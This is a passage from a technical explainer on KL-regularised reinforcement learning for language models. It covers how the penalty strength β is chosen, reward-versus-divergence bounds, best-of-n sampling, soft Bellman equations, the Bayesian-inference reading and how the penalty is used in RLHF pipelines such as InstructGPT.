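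In some experiments they therefore fixed the divergence and let β vary. At each update t, their controller measures the relative error

e_t = clip( (KL(π_t‖π_ref) − K_target) / K_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

and then sets

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t).

Here "clip" means that any value outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2 is replaced by the nearer limit. β rises when the policy is too far from the reference, which pulls it back, and falls when the policy is too close, which lets it move away. The clipping limits each change in β to 2 per cent, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates, and one noisy measurement can't change it much. In one experiment, a model with 124 million parameters had a target of 8 nats.

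This is close to a standard way of solving the budget problem, in which the multiplier rises while the policy is over the budget and falls while it is under. But the controller aims for the target rather than treating it as an upper limit. If a policy reaches its best reward well below the target, the controller keeps lowering β, which encourages the policy to move further from the reference.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

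For a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, everything has a simple formula. Let p₀ be the reference's success rate and p the Gibbs policy's. Every right answer gets the same factor exp(1/β) and every wrong answer gets a factor of 1, so

log( p / (1 − p) ) = log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) ) + 1/β.

The log-odds of success rise by exactly 1/β. Within the right answers, and within the wrong ones, the proportions stay as they were in the reference. The divergence is therefore the same as between two biased coins:

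KL = p log( p / p₀ ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p) / (1 − p₀) ).

Raising the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent increases the log-odds by 2 log 9 ≈ 4.39. This requires β ≈ 0.23 and gives a KL divergence from the reference policy of 1.76 nats. Reaching 90 per cent from other starting rates requires quite different temperatures.

| Reference success rate | β for 90% success | KL at 90% success | KL at 100% success (limit) |
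|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Dymetman uses this kind of comparison to argue against holding β fixed across experiments, because the effect of β depends on how good the reference already is. A target success rate means the same thing for every model. To convert the target into β, we need the reference's success rate p₀, which we can estimate by running the checker on a batch of the reference's answers.

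The conversion works for one prompt at a time. Suppose the reference succeeds 1 per cent of the time on half of the prompts and 19 per cent of the time on the other half, averaging 10 per cent. A β that would raise a 10 per cent success rate to 90 per cent raises these rates to 45 and 95 per cent, for an average of only 70 per cent. A developer who wants 90 per cent on average has to solve for β over the whole set of prompts.

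### How much reward can a budget buy?

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality from the previous section gives a general limit on how much reward a divergence of K can buy. It needs one assumption about the reward's spread under the reference. Write m for E_ref[r]. A reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if

log E_ref[exp( t(r − m) )] ≤ t²σ²/2 for every t.

Roughly, this means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Now put f = t(r − m), with t > 0, into the inequality E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[e^f]. For any policy with divergence K,

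t (E_π[r] − m) ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it gives

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ σ√(2K).

Mroueh proves this bound, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same short argument. The bound applies to every policy, however it was trained, and implies steeply diminishing returns. With σ = 1, a KL divergence of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2, and a gain of 4 requires at least 8 nats.

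For a normally distributed reward, the Gibbs policy reaches the bound exactly. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) shifts its mean by σ²/β and leaves its variance unchanged. The divergence K between the two normal distributions is σ²/(2β²), so the gain σ²/β equals σ√(2K).

The σ in the bound can be larger than the reward's standard deviation under the reference. In the three-response example, that standard deviation is 0.67. Using it for σ at β = 1 would give a limit of 0.52, which is below the actual gain of 0.56. For a reward with a range of width B, the safe choice is σ = B/2, which gives the same limit as the previous section's bound for such rewards (0.77 in the example).

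If high rewards are more common than the sub-Gaussian condition allows, the same KL budget can give a larger gain in reward. Mroueh gives a limit of σ√(2K) + cK for one such class of rewards, where c measures how heavy the tail is. With the exponentially distributed rewards from the previous section, keeping only high-scoring responses raises the expected reward by mK, so the gain grows in proportion to K. Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm can't beat the square-root limit, and that only a reference policy with a heavier upper tail of rewards can raise it.

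For the Gibbs policy itself, Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the bound with an exact formula:

E_π*[r] − E_ref[r] = β ( KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*) ).

This follows from the previous section, where β log Z equals both J(π*) and E_ref[r] + β KL(π_ref‖π*). At β = 1, the example gives 0.297 + 0.268, which matches the gain of 0.56. The gain also equals the covariance, under the reference, between r and exp(r/β)/Z, so we can estimate the whole frontier from scored samples of the reference before any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain. Small values of β required more, because a few high-scoring samples then carry most of the weight.

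All of this measures gain in the reward that the policy optimises. If that reward is a learned proxy, the *gold reward* (a better measure, standing in for what people actually want) can fall further along the frontier while the proxy keeps rising. Aouad and colleagues ask how the useful budget depends on M, the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. In their idealised model, responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The gain in gold reward is then at most

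σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

A budget much larger than log(pM) therefore has no benefit and may do harm. Because of the logarithm, collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only about 2.3 nats to the useful budget.

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and smaller models as proxies, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the peak gain in gold reward for the smallest proxy followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992. √M fitted much worse, at 0.803, but log M reached 0.990, too close to √(log M) to distinguish the two. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. The evidence is strong that returns to preference data are roughly logarithmic, but weaker on the exact form.

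### Best-of-n sampling

*Best-of-n sampling* raises expected reward without training the policy. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward. This makes it a natural benchmark for any method meant to achieve high reward within a KL budget.

Its divergence has a simple formula when no two responses tie and each individual response is very unlikely. Rank responses by reward, so that a draw from the reference has a rank u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) under that density:

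KL = log n + (n − 1) E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because E[log u] is −1/n for the highest of n draws. This gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and only 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound, and that the gap can be large. If the reference gives two responses with equal probability and one scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference's most likely response. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied text, where drawing the same response twice is very unlikely, but unreliable for short answers. They also propose a better estimate, which uses the reference's probability for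 the response that best-of-n selects.

For a normally distributed reward, we can measure how close best-of-n comes to the frontier by comparing the expected maximum of n draws with σ√(2K) at the same divergence.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Best possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |

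Best-of-n gets between 91 and 94 per cent of the possible gain, and loses the rest because it suppresses poor responses too strongly. Best-of-16 returns a response from the bottom half of the reference's range with probability 1 in 65,536. By Mroueh's formula, its forward KL, which averages over the reference, is up to 12.2 nats. The Gibbs policy with the same reverse KL has a forward KL of 1.84 nats, equal to its reverse KL.

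With a right-or-wrong reward, best-of-n is exactly a Gibbs policy, so no policy with the same divergence from the reference has a higher success rate. If any of the n answers is right, it returns a right answer drawn in the reference's proportions, and otherwise it returns a wrong one drawn in the same way. Its success rate is 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ, where p₀ is the reference's success rate. If p₀ is 10 per cent, 16 draws give a success rate of 81 per cent and 22 draws give 90 per cent. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n would overstate the divergence here, because so many answers tie.

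*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares best-of-n with the Gibbs policy for long responses, using sources of text in which each symbol can depend on earlier ones. If n grows exponentially with the length of the response, the divergence per symbol between the two policies goes to zero. Another way to close the gap, studied in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), is to pick among the n samples at random, favouring those with higher rewards. This method has its own temperature, which moves it between the reference policy and ordinary best-of-n.

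Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the distance to the frontier for language models on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model, and responding safely to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n was on or near the estimated frontier at every divergence they tested. Three popular training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, were well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

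The comparison favours best-of-n in one respect, because it uses the reward model on every test prompt, whereas a trained policy has to generalise from its training prompts. DPO doesn't use the reward model at all. The frontier is also estimated from 10,000 samples per prompt, so it cannot include divergences above log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and is least reliable at the high-divergence end. Still, the results suggest that the training methods obtain a good deal less reward than is possible at the divergences they reach. Matching the frontier by sampling takes a lot of computation, however, because at the high-divergence end best-of-n needed almost 10,000 responses for each prompt, and as many calls to the reward model.

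## What changes when decisions come in sequence, and is this Bayesian inference?

So far the policy has made one choice and received one reward. An agent that plays a game or browses the web makes many choices, and each one affects what it can do next. The best policy is still a Gibbs policy at every step, but the reward in its exponent has to include everything the action leads to later.

The standard model of sequential decisions is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s'|s, a) for each possible next state s'. "Markov" means that the reward and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. When a language model writes text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and together they determine the next state. When the model uses a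 search engine, the results may be random, so the next state may be too.

The objective adds up rewards and penalties along the way. From state s, the value of a policy is

V^π(s) = E_π[ Σ_t ( r(s_t, a_t) − β KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t)) ) ].

If the process has no fixed end, a *discount factor* γ below 1 multiplies the terms at step t by γ^t. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that this is equivalent to ending the process with probability 1 − γ after each step.

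### The soft Bellman equations

We can find the best policy by working backwards. At the last step there is only a single choice, which the Gibbs formula already solves. One step earlier, an action brings its immediate reward plus, on average, the best value of the state it leads to:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V*(s')].

The policy at s therefore has to maximise E_π[Q*(s, a)] minus the KL penalty, which is the single-choice problem with Q* in place of the reward. Its solution is

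V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( Q*(s, a)/β )

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β ).

These are the *soft Bellman equations*. The ordinary Bellman equation takes the maximum of Q* over actions, and the soft version approaches that maximum as β falls, provided the reference gives every action some probability. An action's *advantage* is Q* − V*. With discounting, γ multiplies E[V*(s')], and the equations have exactly one solution even if the process never ends. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimal policy is also unique when states and actions are continuous.

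The shortfall identity carries over too. A policy's value falls short of the best by β times the sum of its divergences from π*, averaged over the states that the policy itself visits:

V*(s) − V^π(s) = β E_π[ Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t)‖π*(·|s_t)) ].

### Token penalties add up to the sequence penalty

For language models, we now have two versions of the objective. One treats the whole response as a single action, and the other penalises each token. They are the same, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Averaging the log ratio over responses from π gives the *chain rule* for KL divergence:

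KL(π(y|x)‖π_ref(y|x)) = E_π[ Σ_t KL(π(·|x, y_<t)‖π_ref(·|x, y_<t)) ],

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Random events in the environment add nothing to the sum, since they have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel in the ratio.

In a small example with β = 1, the reference policy starts a response with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. A ends the response with a reward of 1. After B, the policy chooses C (probability 0.2, reward 4) or D (probability 0.8, reward 0).

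Working backwards, we get a value of log(0.2e⁴ + 0.8) ≈ 2.46 after B and 1 after A. The best policy therefore starts with B 81 per cent of the time and, after B, chooses C 93 per cent of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.21 nats at the first token and 1.27 nats at the second. Only 81 per cent of responses reach the second token, so the total is 0.21 + 0.81 × 1.27 ≈ 1.24 nats. Applying the Gibbs formula to the three complete responses gives the same policy and the same total.

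The chain rule averages over prefixes sampled from the trained policy, so changing an early token also changes which later KL penalties apply.

### Tilting each token by its advantage is not enough

In the example, B is the better choice because a policy that has chosen B can then favour C. A shortcut that multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of its advantage under the reference makes A more likely instead, because the reference earns 1 after A and 0.8 on average after B.

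| Policy at β = 1 | A | B then C | B then D | Expected reward | KL from reference | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Optimal | 0.188 | 0.756 | 0.055 | 3.21 | 1.24 | 1.98 |
| Tilted by the reference's advantages | 0.550 | 0.419 | 0.031 | 2.23 | 0.57 | 1.65 |
| First token unchanged, second token optimal | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.034 | 2.36 | 0.63 | 1.73 |

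In this example, the shortcut does worse than leaving the first token's probabilities unchanged. The optimal policy tilts the reference by an advantage that accounts for the optimal policy's later choices and their penalties. We can find it iteratively by computing the new policy's values, including penalties, and using them to tilt the reference again. Here the second round gives the exact optimum.

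Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, find the same shortcut in trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO). Each TRPO update multiplies the current policy by the exponential of its own advantages, ignoring the fact that the new policy will visit different states. Because TRPO measures divergence from the latest policy rather than from a fixed reference, the errors do not build up, and Neu and colleagues prove that exact updates converge to the policy with the highest plain reward. In contrast, they find that A3C, an algorithm with an entropy bonus that makes a similar approximation, can settle on different policies depending on where it starts and on random noise, even in a very simple problem.

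Sequences also complicate the limit as β approaches zero. Suppose that A and B-then-C both earn 1 and B-then-D earns 0. In the limit, the optimal policy is the reference conditioned on top-reward responses. It starts with A five times in six, because the reference follows B with C only a fifth of the time. Jhaveri and colleagues propose computing Q* at a much lower temperature than the one used for choosing actions. The limit is then the reference restricted to the best actions in each state. A and B can both lead to the top reward, so they stay equally likely. Both limiting policies earn the full reward, and the second has more variety in its individual choices.

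### How Todorov and Kappen made the problem linear

The maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation makes it nonlinear, and large problems are hard to solve. A KL penalty can remove this difficulty. If there is no discounting and each action has a certain outcome, put z(s) = exp(V*(s)/β). The soft Bellman equations become

z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s, a)/β) z(s'),

which is linear in z. In the two-token example, z is 2.72 after A and 11.72 after B. At the start it is the average of the two, 7.22, and its logarithm is the best value, 1.98.

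Emanuel Todorov designed a class of problems with this form, in which the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly instead of picking from a list of actions. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that a controller this free would jump to the most desirable state, so the objective includes a KL penalty for departing from the *passive dynamics*, which describe how the system moves when left alone. The penalty also keeps the solution physically possible. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) notes that the passive dynamics give forbidden moves zero probability, so the controller can never use them.

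Let q(x) be the cost of being in state x, and v(x) the lowest expected total cost from there on. The function z(x) = exp(−v(x)) is the *desirability* of the state. *Goal Kernel Planning* (2020) gives the solution as a matrix equation, z = GPz, where P holds the passive transition probabilities and G is a diagonal matrix with entries exp(−q(x)). The best controller multiplies each passive probability by the desirability of the state it leads to, then rescales the results to sum to one. For a task that never ends, the lowest average cost per step is −log λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of GP.

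Hilbert Kappen worked out the continuous-time counterpart for systems where control adds to random noise. The usual control cost there is quadratic, and so is the KL penalty. Shifting the mean of normal noise with variance σ² by u gives a KL divergence of u²/(2σ²) nats, so the penalty is βu²/(2σ²). For the two to match, the control cost must be lower in directions where the noise is larger, as *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) states. When they match, the exponential transformation turns a nonlinear differential equation for the value into a linear one. According to *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets* (2016), Todorov's discrete solution converges to the continuous one as the grid of states and times becomes finer.

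When actions have random outcomes, the equation is no longer linear in z, because the average E[V*(s')] sits inside the exponential. Text generation does meet the conditions for linearity, but the linear system would need one unknown for every possible beginning of a text. For an unfinished response, z is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's possible completions, so we can still estimate it by sampling completions from that policy.

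### Reading the objective as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales. The Gibbs formula multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β) and rescales. To make the match exact, Levine adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step, the *optimality variable*, which is "yes" with probability exp(r(s, a)/β). (Probabilities can't exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the maximum reward arranges this without changing the best policy.) We then ask which sequences of states and actions are likely, given that every optimality variable came out "yes". If outcomes are certain, Bayes' rule answers that a sequence τ has probability proportional to

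π_ref(τ) exp( Σ_t r(s_t, a_t)/β ),

so the posterior is exactly the optimal policy's distribution.

Korbak and colleagues apply this reading to language models, with the whole response as the unknown. The terms correspond as follows.

| Reinforcement learning | Bayesian inference |
|---|---|
| Reference policy π_ref | Prior |
| exp(r/β) | Likelihood |
| Gibbs policy π* | Posterior |
| Z | Probability of the evidence |
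| J(π)/β | Evidence lower bound |
| Training the policy | Variational inference |

*Variational inference* approximates a posterior that is too complicated to compute by searching a family of simpler distributions for the closest one. The search maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the evidence. That bound is J(π)/β, which equals log Z − KL(π‖π*) by the shortfall identity.

The Bayesian interpretation is literal when β = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that readers find a response inoffensive. π* is then the reference policy conditioned on readers finding the response inoffensive. If the reference gives two replies equally often, and readers would find them inoffensive with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the posterior favours the first by three to one.

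The Bayesian reading explains why the objective has a KL penalty and why the penalty takes the form it does, because the penalty plays the part of the prior in Bayes' rule. The reading also separates two kinds of failure, as Korbak and colleagues stress: the target distribution can be wrong, or the trained model can approximate a good target poorly. More reward-model data might help with the first, and a better optimiser with the second.

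It also suggests other ways to approximate the same target. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that supervised training on the reference's responses, with each response weighted by exp(r/β), minimises the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), where π is the model in training. Maximising J minimises the reverse KL instead, so the two generally lead to different policies when the model can't represent π* exactly. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, reward-weighted training did about as well as standard methods. Methods with the same kind of learning signal made nearly identical updates when the samples covered good responses well, but their updates differed when coverage was poor.

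Another option is to sample from the posterior without training the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents whose weights are not public. It runs several copies of the agent in parallel and, at intervals, drops unpromising runs and duplicates promising ones, using a separately trained value function to judge them. On three simulated tasks (online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game), this beat prompting methods, and with enough computation it also beat training with GRPO. The value function predicts the average future reward, whereas the theory requires the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward. In the two-token example, using the average would favour A over B. The simpler target nevertheless performed well compared with the correct one in the paper's experiments, so the difference may be small on these tasks.

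### What the reading leaves to β

In ordinary Bayesian statistics the data determine the strength of the evidence, but here β does. In the example of the two replies, β = 0.5 squares the likelihood ratio and makes the first reply nine times as likely as the second, as if two independent readers had both approved. Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether to count one reader or two. Unless the reward is a log-probability, there is also no natural starting point for choosing β, so Fan calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and the result a "generalized" Bayes update. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing such settings.

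They also note that it doesn't explain why, in RLHF experiments by Bai and colleagues in 2022, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The frontier for normally distributed rewards has the same shape, but a policy partway through training need not lie on it.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that maximising reward without a KL term degrades the text, while methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. Reported successes without the KL term (β = 0) weaken the first point. The reinforcement learning and Bayesian descriptions share an objective and an optimum, so the choice between them depends partly on which leads to better methods.

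### Where exact conditioning and the objective part

The match between posterior and optimal policy requires certain outcomes. With random ones, conditioning on success changes beliefs about luck as well as about actions. Levine derives the resulting equation, which for temperature β is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log E[exp(V(s')/β)],

where the soft Bellman equation has r(s, a) + E[V*(s')]. The logarithm of an average exponential gives most of the weight to the best outcomes.

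Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain, and another gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. At β = 1, exact conditioning assigns the second action a value of log(0.95 + 0.05e¹⁰), or about 7.0, while the KL-regularised objective assigns it its mean reward, 0.5.

| At β = 1, reference choosing each action half the time | Value of the gamble | Value of the certain 1 | Probability of gambling | Expected reward |
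|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 7.0 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.50 |
| KL-regularised objective | 0.5 | 1 | 38% | 0.81 |

Conditioning also gives disasters almost no weight. A coin toss between winning 10 and losing 1,000 has a value of 9.3 at β = 1. Raising β weakens the effect, but the original gamble still has a higher value under conditioning than the certain 1 until β reaches about 7.3.

The Gibbs variational principle shows what has gone wrong. The logarithm of the average exponential is the best value an agent could get if it could change the environment's probabilities, with a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence from the true ones. Real agents can't change those probabilities. In the example, the agent would raise its chance of winning from 5 per cent to 99.9 per cent, for an average payoff of 9.99 minus a penalty of about 2.99.

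Levine's remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and search only over policies. The soft-optimal policy then gives the distribution closest to the posterior in reverse KL among those the search allows. So KL-regularised reinforcement learning is still variational inference when outcomes are random, but the search deliberately excludes the true posterior, and even a perfectly trained model of unlimited capacity would not match it.

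For a language model writing a single response, the two agree because each token fully determines the next state. They can differ once a model uses tools or talks with people. Hwang and colleagues include the environment's transitions in the prior, so when a tool's answers are random, their sampler favours lucky runs as well as good decisions. This does no harm if the agent can repeat the task in a simulator and keep the best run, but the selected runs would be misleading as evidence of how the agent should act when it has only one try.

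O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that a reinforcement learning agent has to control a system it doesn't yet know. Inference over optimality variables doesn't account for that uncertainty, so it gives the agent no reason to try an action just to learn from it. They show that a modified version, K-learning, does account for the uncertainty, and they relate it to Thompson sampling, an established exploration method.

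### Does regularisation reduce the data needed?

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to learn from samples, and a KL penalty can make this easier. Suppose the agent estimates the reward of each response with an error f(y) and plays the Gibbs policy for its estimates. For small errors, the shortfall in J is about Var(f)/(2β), where the variance is under π*. Errors typically shrink like 1/√N with N samples, so the shortfall shrinks like 1/N. Without the penalty, an agent that mistakes the second-best response for the best loses the whole gap between them, and the worst-case loss shrinks only like 1/√N.

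Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result of this kind for agents that learn as they go. *Regret* is the total shortfall in the objective over T rounds. Earlier bounds for this setting grew like √T. Their algorithm acts on optimistic estimates of the reward, and for single choices its regret is at most of the order of

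(d/β) log(N_R T),

where N_R is the number of candidate reward functions and d measures how often new data can still surprise the learner. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by 10 and log T by only 1.5. For sequences of H steps, the bound gains a factor of H² and still grows logarithmically in T. (H is a length of time from here on, not an entropy.)

The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. Zhao and colleagues connect the result to the observation that large language models improve a great deal from only tens of thousands of samples. The theorem may partly explain this, but a pretrained model can also produce good responses before this training begins, and the bound doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

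For sequences, Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, settles how many samples are necessary in one standard setting. The learner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but not the transition probabilities. It can ask a simulator for a random next state from any state and action. Let K be the number of state-action pairs (not the KL budget of the previous section), and let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon. To get within ε of the best value from every starting state, the learner needs about

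KH³ / ( ε max{ε, β} )

samples, apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term of order KH. A simple method achieves this: sample every pair equally often, estimate the transition probabilities from the frequencies, and solve the soft Bellman equations as if the estimates were true.

If ε is larger than β, the formula requires KH³/ε² samples, the same as without regularisation, and making ε ten times smaller takes a hundred times the data. If ε is smaller than β, which is the fast regime, it requires KH³/(βε) samples, and making ε ten times smaller takes only ten times the data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with K = 1,000, H = 100, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10 billion samples, compared with 100 billion without the penalty. The best earlier guarantee in the fast regime was the smaller of KH³/ε² and KH⁵/(βε), which left open whether the faster rate required extra factors of H.

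Liu also proves a matching lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs in the worst case, even if it chooses where to sample as it goes. The bound holds when ε is at most of the order of min{H, H²/β}. Some such condition is unavoidable because the reference policy is always within H³/(8β) of the best value. If ε is larger than that, as it is when the penalty β is strong enough, the learner needs no data. When β is larger than about H, the theorems do not settle how many samples are needed for ε between the orders of H²/β and H³/β.

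Simulations on a small problem with two choices agree with the rates. With a horizon of H = 40 and between 100 and 30 million samples per pair, the measured shortfall stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted curve, and the transition between regimes occurred where the formula predicts. In the fast regime, the shortfall grew as H^3.02. This growth is roughly cubic because the agent revisits the same uncertain state, so one estimation error counts many times. When Liu rewrote the problem so that no state could recur, the exponent fell to about 2.

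Exact conditioning takes much more data to learn than the soft-optimal policy. In Liu's example, the learner chooses between a steady reward of 1/4 per step and a gamble that gives a reward of 1 per step forever with some tiny probability and otherwise nothing. At H/β = 32, exact conditioning favours the gamble even when its chance of success is only about one in 9 million, so the learner has to detect a chance that small. Any method with fewer than about 3 million samples per state-action pair can misjudge the posterior probability of gambling by 0.3 or more on average. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with H/β. Adding such a rare event hardly changes the soft-optimal policy, so a learner can estimate that policy from few samples.

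The gains from regularisation apply only to the regularised objective. Someone who uses the penalty only to reach the highest unregularised reward must make β small. With a uniform reference and |A| actions, staying within ε of the unregularised optimum requires a β of about ε/(H log|A|), which is back in the slow regime. Liu's setting is also nearly the reverse of text generation, where the transitions are known and the reward must be learned. The single-choice bound of Zhao and colleagues is closer to text generation, but it too describes an idealised learner that can search all the candidate reward functions, not a neural network trained by gradient steps.

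## How is the penalty used in reinforcement learning from human feedback?

RLHF usually has three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training a reward model on people's choices between responses, and reinforcement learning on the reward minus the KL penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how these stages turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

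### From example answers to a reward model

InstructGPT's first stage trained a model on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. This supervised model is both the starting point for reinforcement learning and the reference policy, so the KL divergence between the policy and the reference starts at zero.

For the second stage, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

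To turn choices into numbers, the pipeline assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The probability that a person prefers response a to response b is

P(a ≻ b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference in reward is therefore the log-odds of the preference. Equal rewards give an even split, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Writing y_w for the response that the person chose and y_l for the other, training minimises the average of

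−log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ).

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if one point lower.

The formula makes the strong assumption that one scale of quality explains everyone's choices. It implies that if people prefer a to b by three to one and b to c by three to one, they prefer a to c by nine to one. The model can't represent circular preferences, and it treats disagreement between people as noise, even though people disagree often. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups and tested reward models on a group left out of training. The models predicted that group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on.

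Only differences between scores matter, so comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the scale. Ouyang and colleagues shift the scores so that the contractors' own answers average zero, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

### One score at the end, a charge at every token

In the third stage, the policy generates responses to new prompts, and the reward model gives each complete response a single score. The penalty, however, splits into one term per token, as shown earlier. The usual implementation penalises each token in proportion to its log ratio and adds the reward model's score at the last token.

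Suppose the policy summarises a post as "Lost my keys", followed by a token that ends the text. The reward model gives the summary a score of 1.5, and β = 0.1.

| Token | Policy | Reference | Log ratio | Charge | Score | Total from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.386 | 0.139 | | 1.343 |
| my | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.018 | | 1.482 |
| keys | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.693 | −0.069 | | 1.500 |
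| (end of text) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.069 | 1.5 | 1.431 |

The charge for "keys" is a small refund, because the policy gives that word a lower probability than the reference does.

The last column adds up the score and penalties from each token onwards, and the algorithm uses this sum to evaluate the token. Every token's sum includes the final score but excludes the penalties on earlier tokens. If the whole penalty were applied at the end with the score, the total for the response would still be 1.343, but the sums for later tokens would also include the penalties on earlier ones.

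These totals are undiscounted, which matters because the score comes at the end. Jaques and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 per note in their melody experiments, which worked because most of their rewards arrived during the melody. With the same factor here, the score of 1.5 would count for only 0.19 at the first token, and for almost nothing at the start of a full-length summary.

Most of this work uses *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). PPO samples a batch of responses and makes a token more likely if the total reward that followed was higher than a separate *value network* predicted. It also limits each update. In the InstructGPT runs, changing a token's probability by more than about 20 per cent at once did not improve the objective any further. Unlike the KL penalty, this limit compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch. Many small updates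 in the same direction can still take the policy a long way from the reference, and only the KL penalty discourages this.

### How the practice developed

Four papers introduced the penalty to language-model training. They differ in the source of the reward, the reference policy and the size of β.

| Work | Source of the reward | Scale of the reward | Reference | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Hand-written rules | Set by hand | Network trained on melodies or molecules | 0.5 (melodies), 2.85 (molecules) |
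| Ziegler and colleagues | People's choices among four texts | Variance 1 on the reference's responses | Pretrained GPT-2 | 0.1 (news summaries), 0.03 (Reddit summaries), varied for style tasks |
| Stiennon and colleagues | People's choices between two summaries | Log-odds of preference | Supervised model | 0.05 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | People's rankings of four to nine responses | Log-odds of preference | Supervised model | 0.02 |

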